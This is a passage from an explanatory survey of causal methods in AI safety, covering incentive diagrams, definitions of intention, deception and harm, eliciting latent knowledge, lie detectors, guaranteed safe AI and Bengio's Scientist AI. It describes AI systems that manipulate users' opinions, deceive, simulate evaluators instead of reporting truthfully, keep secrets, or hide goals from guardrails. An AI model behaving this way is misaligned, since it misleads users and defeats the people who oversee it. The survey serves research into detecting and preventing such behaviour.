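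In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, almost any network can match almost any algorithm for the same task. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that every layer preserves all the information in the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

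For example, suppose the adding network really calculates y + z first, but its activations still contain enough detail to work out x, y and z. A flexible mapping can read all three numbers from both runs, calculate 4 + 7 + 3 itself, and write back activations that make the network output 14. The swap then seems to confirm that the network calculates x + y, although the mapping did the addition.

This also happens in practice, even with networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, untrained language models reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Linear mappings came close to 100% only for a fully trained model.

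They discuss several possible restrictions:

- **Allowing only linear mappings.** This is reasonable if the network stores the variables linearly, but the swaps cannot establish that it does.
- **Weighing accuracy against complexity.** A simple mapping that fits well is better evidence than a complicated one, but nobody has a principled way to set the exchange rate.
- **Testing on new cases.** When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the flexible mapping failed.

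Researchers disagree about how much a search limited to linear representations would miss. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts this for small recurrent networks, but states that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Othello-GPT gives both sides reason for caution, because reading its board state seemed to require a non-linear probe until Nanda and colleagues described the discs differently.

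### Is the evidence circular?

A footnote in *General agents contain world models* raises another objection, that an interpretability test for world models risks assuming what it is meant to establish. Researchers using this test count a representation as a world model if editing it changes the agent's behaviour as a real change in the world should. But according to Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that behaves well under such changes must already have a causal model.

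How strong the objection is depends on how researchers choose what to edit. Li and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board, then tested what happened when they edited the network's representation of it. The edits could have failed, as they did in the one-layer network, so the result was observed rather than assumed.

The usual method for finding mappings is more vulnerable because it trains the mapping to make the swaps succeed. This resembles Sofia's argument with Omar, in which an action counted as an intervention on B only if it had the effect she predicted. Checking the mapping on new inputs helps, but Sutter and colleagues' mappings passed that check even on untrained networks, as long as the names were familiar.

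### Following an edit over time

Recent studies apply these methods to learned simulators, which predict many steps ahead. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two simulators that had learned the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions from both, and shifting the activations in the directions the probes had found produced corresponding changes in the predictions.

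An edit to a simulator's internal state can change its next prediction without changing its later ones. If we edit the represented position of a red block, for example, the next frame may show it touching a blue one. A simulator that models how blocks move should then predict that the blue block moves too, but another might return the red block to its old position. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires a single edit to produce the intended sequence of later predictions, and compares the result with those of random edits and edits to the wrong target. *RolloutFaith* (2026), which is about visual world models, finds that earlier evaluations did not measure how one internal edit affects later predictions.

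Later predictions that follow the edit may still be wrong about the world. A simulator trained on the robot operator's logs could respond consistently to every edit and still overestimate how often a push works. To detect that error, researchers have to compare its predictions with the results of real interventions. *RolloutFaith* describes a 2026 test called The Intervention Gap that does this by making the same change in the real and simulated environments.

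## How do causal diagrams help to define and predict unsafe behaviour?

Designers can draw a causal influence diagram before they build a system, whereas researchers can look inside a network only after it has been trained. The diagram can help designers work out which parts of the world the system would benefit from changing. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists uses of such models in AI safety, including studying systems that tamper with their own reward and recommenders that polarise their users' politics, and defining honesty, deception and manipulation.

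### A recommender that changes its users

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests but don't want the system to manipulate the user's opinions to get more clicks.

Suppose the user starts with moderate opinions. Neutral posts leave them moderate, while provocative posts make them extreme. The table shows the share of posts the user clicks on.

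| Posts | With moderate opinions | With extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 20% |
| Provocative | 8% | 20% |

Neutral posts get clicks 10% of the time, while provocative posts get clicks 20% of the time because the user's opinions become extreme. A system that maximises clicks will therefore choose provocative posts, although the user initially likes them less.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by a counterfactual. Let the system follow an optimal policy, but give a variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected utility:

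E[U with X as it would be under d | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

In the example, we keep the provocative posts but give the user the opinions that neutral posts would have produced. The click rate falls from 20% to 8%, so the system has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

Designers can check for such incentives without knowing any of these numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Here the path is posts → changed opinions → clicks. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system can't change them, so they are not on such a path.

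An incentive can exist only if there is a path, whatever the numbers are. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, and the diagram doesn't show how strong one would be.

The diagrams can also show which variables a system has an incentive to respond to. In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of their education and hence their grades. Every optimal predictor will therefore respond to race, even though race is not one of its inputs. Hiding the school from the predictor removes this incentive but makes the predictions less accurate. Designers may want some response incentives, such as an incentive to respond to a shutdown button.

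### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to change opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path from posts through changed opinions to the reward. In the example, the predicted click rate is 10% for neutral posts and 8% for provocative posts, so the system chooses neutral posts. It still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, which it can do by finding posts that suit the user.

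The change lowers the real click rate from 20% to 10%. It also means that if the user's interests shift for an unrelated reason, the system will keep catering to the old ones until somebody updates the model.

The prediction model must also estimate what the original user would click on, without including the effects of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. But *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers commonly train such models on past user data. Suppose the data come from users who all began with moderate opinions and then spent months seeing either only neutral posts or only provocative ones. The model will predict click rates of 10% for neutral posts and 20% for provocative ones, so the recommender will choose provocative posts again.

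If provocative posts had not changed anyone's opinions, the model would have learned 8% and the recommender would have chosen neutral posts. So the recommender's policy still depends on how posts change opinions, even though no path in the diagram shows this. Kenton and colleagues show such dependences by adding a node for the mechanism behind each variable, such as the rule for how opinions respond to posts. They conclude that the path criterion is reliable only when no mechanism other than an agent's policy depends on another mechanism.

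### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the idea of predicted clicks into a general method. They call part of an environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, as a person's political beliefs may be. They then train the agent to ignore any benefit it gets by changing the delicate part. The objective for an action a is

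E[U if the agent does a, but the delicate part is as it would be under a default action]

The simplest way to approximate this is to freeze a model of the user's original opinions. Designers can also estimate how the opinions would develop on their own, or simulate how they would develop under a policy the designers trust. Those estimates can account for changes in opinion that the recommender doesn't cause.

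In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing on it. A long path is worth 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The new objective calculates rewards as if the person were still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, however, the agent takes the short path and has no reason to rescue them.

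Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and visited more often if they got good recommendations. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still changed, as they did even when the recommendations were random.

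An agent can change something without having an incentive to change it. If moderate users clicked on 12% of provocative posts instead of 8%, a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks would choose provocative posts, and users' opinions would become extreme as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They consider stability hard to prove and note that earlier proposals of the same kind relied on it without saying so.

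The objective is also difficult to measure. It combines the clicks that follow one action with the opinions that would have followed another, and no user experiences both. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments cannot identify the objective, except for effects within a single time step. Designers therefore need a simulator or additional assumptions.

### Who draws the diagram?

Incentive analysis requires someone to draw a correct causal diagram. Everitt and colleagues argue that the causal relationships often follow from how designers build an agent and its objective. But even when every component of a system is known, it may be unclear which parts to draw as agents.

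Kenton and colleagues describe a common design in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. If a researcher treats only the critic as an agent, its utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the path criterion finds no incentive to influence the world. Yet the system as a whole is clearly trying to obtain reward, and the criterion finds that incentive if the researcher treats the two components as one agent. Treating them as two agents is also accurate, but the criterion was not designed for diagrams with more than one agent.

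To settle such questions by experiment, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on an icy floor with a square on each side. The mouse reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it with probability

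0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, a mouse that goes right finds it with probability 0.30. A mouse that has learned about the change will go left, which is evidence that it is an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

The same kind of experiment can distinguish goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to react to changes in the ice. This shows that its position was a means and the cheese was the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can alter every mechanism. Another assumption fails when a human and a robot share a goal, and the procedure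 then treats them as a single agent.

The definition classifies thermostats in a debatable way. A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues classify most reinforcement learning policies similarly. The trained policy by itself is generally not an agent, but the training process is. This may seem odd to someone worried about what a finished system will do, though a finished language model can adapt to changes described in a prompt.

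The experiments also cannot determine which variables to include. If a diagram of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its utility. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates a later step. Given a causal graph and the variables that directly contribute value, its algorithm adds the utility nodes and the arrows into them, but researchers still have to supply the graph.

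The path criterion of Everitt and colleagues also covers only one decision, but a modern agent may make hundreds. To apply it to such an agent, researchers can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or fix the agent's later policies and analyse the next action. Neither method helps if nobody can list the relevant variables in advance, as when an agent browses unfamiliar websites.

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language model draw the diagram itself. The model lists external factors, available actions and objectives, and links them by cause and effect. It then consults the diagram when it acts, and revises it after seeing the results. For example, an agent asked to forward an email might add a node for confidential information in the attachment. People can inspect the diagram for missing risks. But the diagram is text the model generates,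 and it may not match the process that produces the model's choices.

### Intention

An AI system can have an incentive to do something without doing it. For example, a recommender that has never tried provocative posts may not have discovered that they help it meet its objective, even though the best policy would use them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines intention by an agent's reasons for the policy it actually follows. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would serve its objective equally well, provided that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

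In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the fire costs Bob 10. Burning the garage is then worth 90 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

- If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100. Bob would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money.
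- If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0. Bob would still want the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

In the formal definition, an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables Y if, for some alternative policy π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set would do. The last condition keeps out side effects. The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

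By this test, the recommender intends to make its user's opinions extreme, because neutral posts would also get clicks 20% of the time if those opinions were going to become extreme anyway. Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, which is that the diagram contains a path from the decision through the variable to the utility.

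The conclusion about Alice's car matches one ordinary meaning of intention, but the law often uses a broader one. Under the narrower definition, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money does not intend to kill the passengers. Lawyers would call the deaths indirectly intended, because the bomber foresaw them and they were nearly certain. An AI system could likewise foresee great damage and cause it without intending it in the narrower sense.

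### Testing the intentions of trained systems

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that uses only behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome and observe whether the system changes what it does. This test agrees with the original definition if the system always responds optimally and changes its policy only to gain utility.

One test case is CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right kept running to the right even when researchers placed the coin in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end of the level once it had the coin, so it did intend to get the coin.

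Ward and colleagues tried the same test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

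In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user had mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 adopted an intermediate goal and first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

A third test gave a disputed result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added, "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations:

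- GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. In that case it did not intend to teach the user to make explosives.
- GPT-4 may have recognised them from the start, and the extra sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In that case the result may have been intended.

A sentence in a prompt can both guarantee an outcome and reveal new information, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A control prompt that named C-4 without saying what the user knew would help. The published tests are individual conversations, so they illustrate the method but do not measure how often GPT-4 has a given intention.

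### Deception

The causal definition of deception builds on intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a version in which agent A deceives agent B about a statement if A intentionally causes B's decision, B believes the statement although it is false, and A does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it had observed that the statement was false.

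The paper's example is a game between a defender, who is usually strong but sometimes weak, and an attacker, who can see only whether the defender defends or retreats. The defender's best policy is to defend every time, and the attacker's is to attack only if the defender retreats. A weak defender would be willing to retreat if the attacker were guaranteed not to attack, so when it defends, it intends to prevent an attack. The attacker acts as if the defender were strong, and a weak defender knows that it is not, so it deceives the attacker.

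Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines it by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. Suppose a shop's chatbot is rewarded for sales and has learned from customer reviews the false claim that a supplement cures colds. If it keeps repeating the claim and customers keep buying, the survey's definition counts this as deception. The three-part definition does not if the chatbot itself acts as though the claim were true.

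The survey's definition is easier to test because it doesn't require assumptions about mental states. According to the survey, intention still matters in some cases, such as when a model's written reasoning suggests a strategy to manipulate someone. Preventing the behaviour also requires knowing whether the chatbot is mistaken or says whatever increases sales. Correcting its information might be enough in the first case, but not in the second.

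### Harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, write the expected harm of a decision d, compared with a default d₀, as

E[max(0, Y under d₀ − Y under d)]

where Y is 1 if things go well for the person and 0 if they do not. Because the difference never counts as less than zero, benefits to some people do not cancel harm to others.

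In the hospital example, if the default is no treatment, the expected harm of treating severe patients is the share of them who would recover only if untreated. Even a randomised trial cannot determine that share, as the first section explained.

Whether an action counts as harm can depend on the default action it is compared with. Suppose Alice could give Bob her golf clubs but keeps them. She has harmed him if the default is to give them, but has only failed to benefit him if the default is to keep them. Richens and colleagues find the second result more intuitive. A rival definition that compares her choice with every possible alternative implies that she harmed him.

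In another of their examples, an officer does not rescue a drowning soldier. If the officer had pulled him out, a gunman would have shot the soldier dead. Richens and colleagues' definition therefore assigns no harm to the officer's choice. The rival definition can assign harm, because it allows a comparison with a case where the officer rescues the soldier and the gunman still does not fire.

### How far does past behaviour predict future behaviour?

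All these definitions depend on what an agent would do, or what it expects to happen, in situations that may never have occurred. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent's choices under a huge range of changes to its environment can reveal its causal model. Bellot and colleagues ask what we can predict after watching an agent in only one environment. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some internal causal model and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that environment.

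In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Its experience gives these results:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Good outcome with A | Good outcome with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Poor | 60% | 33% | 33% |

B works for 60% of patients overall and A for 40%, so the AI prefers B. We then tell it that all its new patients take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. We might expect the AI to still choose B, since B works for everyone whose blood pressure was already good.

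But blood pressure may share hidden causes with the outcome, such as fitness. The AI's experience doesn't show how patients with poor blood pressure would respond to each treatment once the second drug had corrected it. In the AI's internal model, the treatments might work for all of these patients or for none. The overall success rate it expects could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% for B and from 20% to 80% for A, so we can't rule out either choice.

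The prediction would be safe if good blood pressure had been more common. If 90% of the original patients had it, the AI would expect B to succeed at least 90% of the time and A at most 55%. In general, when the agent observes nothing before choosing, we can rule out a decision d* after an intervention do(Z = z) if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P(Y = 1, z | do(d)) > P(Y = 1, z | do(d*)) + 1 − P(z | do(d*))

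Bellot and colleagues also calculated what happens when we know less about the AI. The table shows how much better or worse the AI might consider B than A, in percentage points.

| What we assume | Worst case for B | Best case for B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI correctly predicts the effects of its treatments | −40 | +80 |
| Its predictions may be slightly wrong | −55 | +88 |
| It pursues a substitute goal, which it achieves in at least 90% of cases with a good outcome | −64 | +82 |
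| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows what | −100 | +100 |

In the last row, the AI's past behaviour gives no information about its choice. Bellot and colleagues proved that this is true whenever an agent knows which variables a shift will affect, but neither we nor the agent knows anything else about the shift.

We can narrow the range by observing the agent in more environments, or by learning enough about the causal structure to rule out some hidden common causes, but some of the agent's beliefs would still be unknown. For example, if the AI made accurate predictions about severely ill patients in the hospital, we could conclude only that it believes its treatment harms between 0% and 30% of them.

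An agent's beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a person if its expected result would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour in one environment can never show either that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense or that it believes they are close to fair.

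## Can safety methods rely on an AI's own model of the world?

Watching an agent in one environment reveals little about what it believes would happen in another. Some safety researchers therefore want to work directly with a model of the world, either by getting an AI to report what it has learned or by building the AI around a model that people can check. The proposals differ in what this model must contain and in who could find its mistakes.

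| Proposal | What the model must contain | Who checks it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Whatever the AI has learned about its surroundings, including events that no sensor shows | People, on questions they can answer themselves | The AI learns to give the answers people would believe |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A mathematical description of a system and its environment | People check the description, and software checks the proofs | Something happens that the description leaves out |
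| Scientist AI | Probabilities for many possible causal explanations of the data | Training rewards consistency with the data, and people can read the explanations | The predictions are honest but wrong, or a hidden goal survives training |
| Structural causal world models | The conditions in which a machine can operate safely, and their causes | Engineers, with automated checks | The engineers miss a cause |

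### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many plans for operating the vault's equipment. For each plan, a trained model predicts what the vault's camera would show, and the AI chooses a plan with a video that people would rate highly. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

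The best-looking video might come from a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and play an old recording to the camera. The predictor must have represented this trick in some way to predict the video. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI to report such facts.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". People would train it on simple cases where they know the answer and hope its answers stay truthful in harder ones.

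To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, but with different variables. The AI's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the people's network has a single variable for where the diamond is. Two kinds of reporter could then learn to answer the question:

- **A direct translator** looks through the AI's variables for the diamond and converts the result into the people's variable.
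- **A human simulator** takes only the plan and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and plays an old recording | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

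People can label only the first two cases reliably, and both reporters get those right. If people ever mislabel an example, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

### Two fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues propose a series of fixes and look for a counterexample to each. One fix is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the operator exploits one of 100 weaknesses that a person could discover in the camera's software. Observers who do not think of that weakness will believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter that simulates them will give the wrong answer and lose reward.

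Training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator, but it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

Another fix uses the order of the predictor's calculations, in which the predicted video comes last. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, whereas a human simulator can't answer until the predictor has produced the video. Training could therefore penalise reporters for using variables that the predictor calculates late.

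In the counterexample, a skilled thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief controls the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it is certain that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so. This reporter can often answer earlier than the direct translator, so the penalty favours it.

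Christiano and colleagues reject a fix if it fails in any plausible case, because they want methods that still work for AI systems far more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore show that human simulators are possible, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

### A theorem about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem with causal influence diagrams. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent's own causal model makes most probable. They prove that in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers are the same for a capable enough agent with enough information. This supports rewarding correct answers, but a person or program has to decide which answers are correct.

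Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 computer programs as correct or faulty, and misses the same subtle fault in 20 of them. An honest AI that notices the fault agrees with 980 of the labels, while an AI that predicts the engineer's labels agrees with all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues proved that if an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training simulates the evaluator.

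Removing the 20 mistakes does not solve the problem, because an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training might still make some elsewhere. If so, a training method that does not distinguish between equally successful agents may still produce the simulator, and feedback on behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

The theorem does not give a probability for the bad outcome. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others, so one of them might reliably lead to honesty. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internal calculations as well as its answers.

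### Experiments with secrets and lies

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduces three families of language models trained to keep secrets, such as the user's gender. The researchers tested methods for discovering these secrets, some using only the models' answers and others also using their activations. The methods made auditors more successful at uncovering what the models knew.

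The researchers in these experiments knew when an auditor was right because they had planted the secrets themselves, but nobody could check an answer about the thief's recording this way.

Lie detectors, which are usually probes that classify a model's activations as honest or deceptive, face a similar problem. In ordinary training examples, true statements are often more familiar than false ones, and the model is usually following an instruction when it makes them, so a probe could learn to detect familiarity or obedience instead of honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training data designed to break both correlations. One example is the false statement "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", which contains a familiar pair of names. In other examples, the model is asked for the symbol of a chemical element and told to give the wrong answer, so it can be truthful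 only by disobeying.

This removes two shortcuts, but not the one that makes the vault example hard. People know where Krasnodar is, and in all such examples "this is true" and "people believe this is true" have the same label, so a probe could learn either. A useful test would include facts that the researchers know but the labelers get wrong.

### Guaranteed safe AI

People could write the world model themselves instead of relying on the AI's. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system and its environment behave. A specification states which behaviour is acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification in the world model.

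For example, suppose an AI controls the outlet of a reservoir that overflows if the water rises above 100 centimetres. According to the world model, rivers and rain add at most 5 centimetres an hour. The AI proposes a controller that releases at least 5 centimetres an hour whenever the level is above 90. The proof needs only two cases:

- If the level is 90 or lower, it will be at most 95 an hour later.
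- If the level is between 90 and 100, it will not rise.

A reservoir that starts at or below 100 therefore never overflows while the controller is running. Verifying this does not require simulating every possible sequence of rainfall or trusting the AI that designed the controller.

Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes a similar method for systems too complicated for such a simple proof. A neural network searches for a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe. Finding the function may be very hard, but a small trusted program can check it with little computation.

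Critics of the approach object that real environments cannot be modelled well enough. If a storm adds 8 centimetres an hour, more than the model allows, the proof is still valid but the reservoir overflows. The model could be changed to allow for 8 centimetres, but if the outlet can release only 6, no controller can meet the specification. Allowing for more possibilities makes a guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. A model of a city or the internet would also have to cover people who react to the AI or attack it.

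Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to examine carefully. Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in subjects whose causal structure is uncertain, such as ecology or the economy. A proof could then show that a model of the economy does not contradict itself, but not that it is correct.

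One partial remedy is to compare the model with reality while the system is running. A monitor at the reservoir could detect that the water is rising faster than the model allows and switch to a backup controller. This works only if the warning comes early enough and the backup can handle the rising water.

### From gatekeepers to secure software

The *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has £59 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), builds tools for this approach. Its original plan also had the political aim of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

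In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency no longer saw a need to develop specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general ones had improved so quickly. According to Ammann, the programme moved £18 million from that work to the tools. It also gave less weight to gatekeepers, because timely international agreement on them had become less likely, and now aims to make society more resilient.

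The first applications are in cybersecurity, a sensible place to start because a program's instructions define its behaviour much more precisely than any equation defines a city's. There is also a precedent in a project of the US military research agency DARPA, where verified software that included seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs needed to verify software have been slow to write for large systems, the problem Ammann expects AI to solve. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

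Verified software could make it harder for an AI to break into a computer. But it does not provide the checked model that the original proposal needed for general use, which would have to cover everything a powerful AI might affect.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, leads research on a "Scientist AI" that would learn its own model of the world but have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed the design, in which one part generates theories to explain data and another uses those theories to answer questions.

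Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) express the idea mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their ideal predictor starts by assigning a probability to every structural causal model it can express, perhaps favouring those with short descriptions. It then updates these probabilities on a fixed set of data and answers questions by averaging over the models. A real system could only approximate this procedure.

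The training data must distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true". Suppose a shop's website praises a supplement as a cure for colds. Before seeing the page, the predictor gives the claim a probability of 10%. Shops would publish such praise 90% of the time if the supplement worked and 80% of the time if it didn't, so the updated probability is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.11

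This predictor explains why the page exists and treats it as very weak evidence about colds, whereas a system that imitated the page would repeat the claim. Bengio and colleagues state what converting ordinary text into such records must achieve, but do not supply a finished method.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

The second requirement is consequence-invariance, which means training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it publishes an answer. This matters because predictions affect the world. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if customers stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic, and that they will panic if a trusted AI predicts failure.

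Forecasts of 10% and 99% are both correct, since publishing either makes it true. But the average squared error is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.01 for the 99% forecast. Developers who kept whichever predictor had the lower error would favour the one that destroys the bank, and they could do this without intending to create an AI with goals.

Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an intervention. To forecast whether a bank will fail, the predictor separately estimates the probability of failure if the published forecast is 10%, P(failure | do(publish 10%)), and if it is 99%, P(failure | do(publish 99%)). Neither result influences its training. When publishing any of several answers would make that answer correct, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer one. The system therefore still makes a decision that affects the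 bank, although the predictor does not make it.

Developers would have to follow the rule strictly. They may include what happened to the bank in the data for a later training run, but they may not choose a version of the predictor because its published forecasts came true.

### How small is the chance of a hidden goal?

A predictor could still become dangerous by accident. Before an answer is released, a guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates to check whether releasing it would raise the risk of specified harms too much. To cause a harm that requires many steps, a predictor would therefore have to underestimate the risk repeatedly and in a coordinated way.

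Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how far they are from the honest ideal. They proved that, under their assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

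They argue that R is tiny because coordinated errors are rare among all possible errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm. The second claim is harder to assess. Training rewards the ability to work out schemes, because predicting what a scheming person will do requires it. If that ability often came with a tendency to scheme, C could be large. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. LawZero has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

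The guarantee also does not cover unintended errors. Suppose an experiment has a 2% chance of causing harm according to one causal theory and a 60% chance according to another, and the guardrail blocks anything above 5%. If the predictor gives the second theory a probability of 10%, the estimated risk is 7.8% and the guardrail blocks the experiment. If limited data lead the predictor to give that theory only 1%, the estimate is 2.6% and the experiment goes ahead.

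Eliciting latent knowledge also remains partly unsolved. The predictor can break a question into intermediate statements that people can read in ordinary language, each with a probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs it cannot express in words might stay hidden, but reply that a hidden goal would still have to produce coordinated errors. That reply again depends on C and R.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as AI agents and that the method falls short in theory and practice. No working system is available yet to settle the matter. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models.

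### A model of when a car can drive safely

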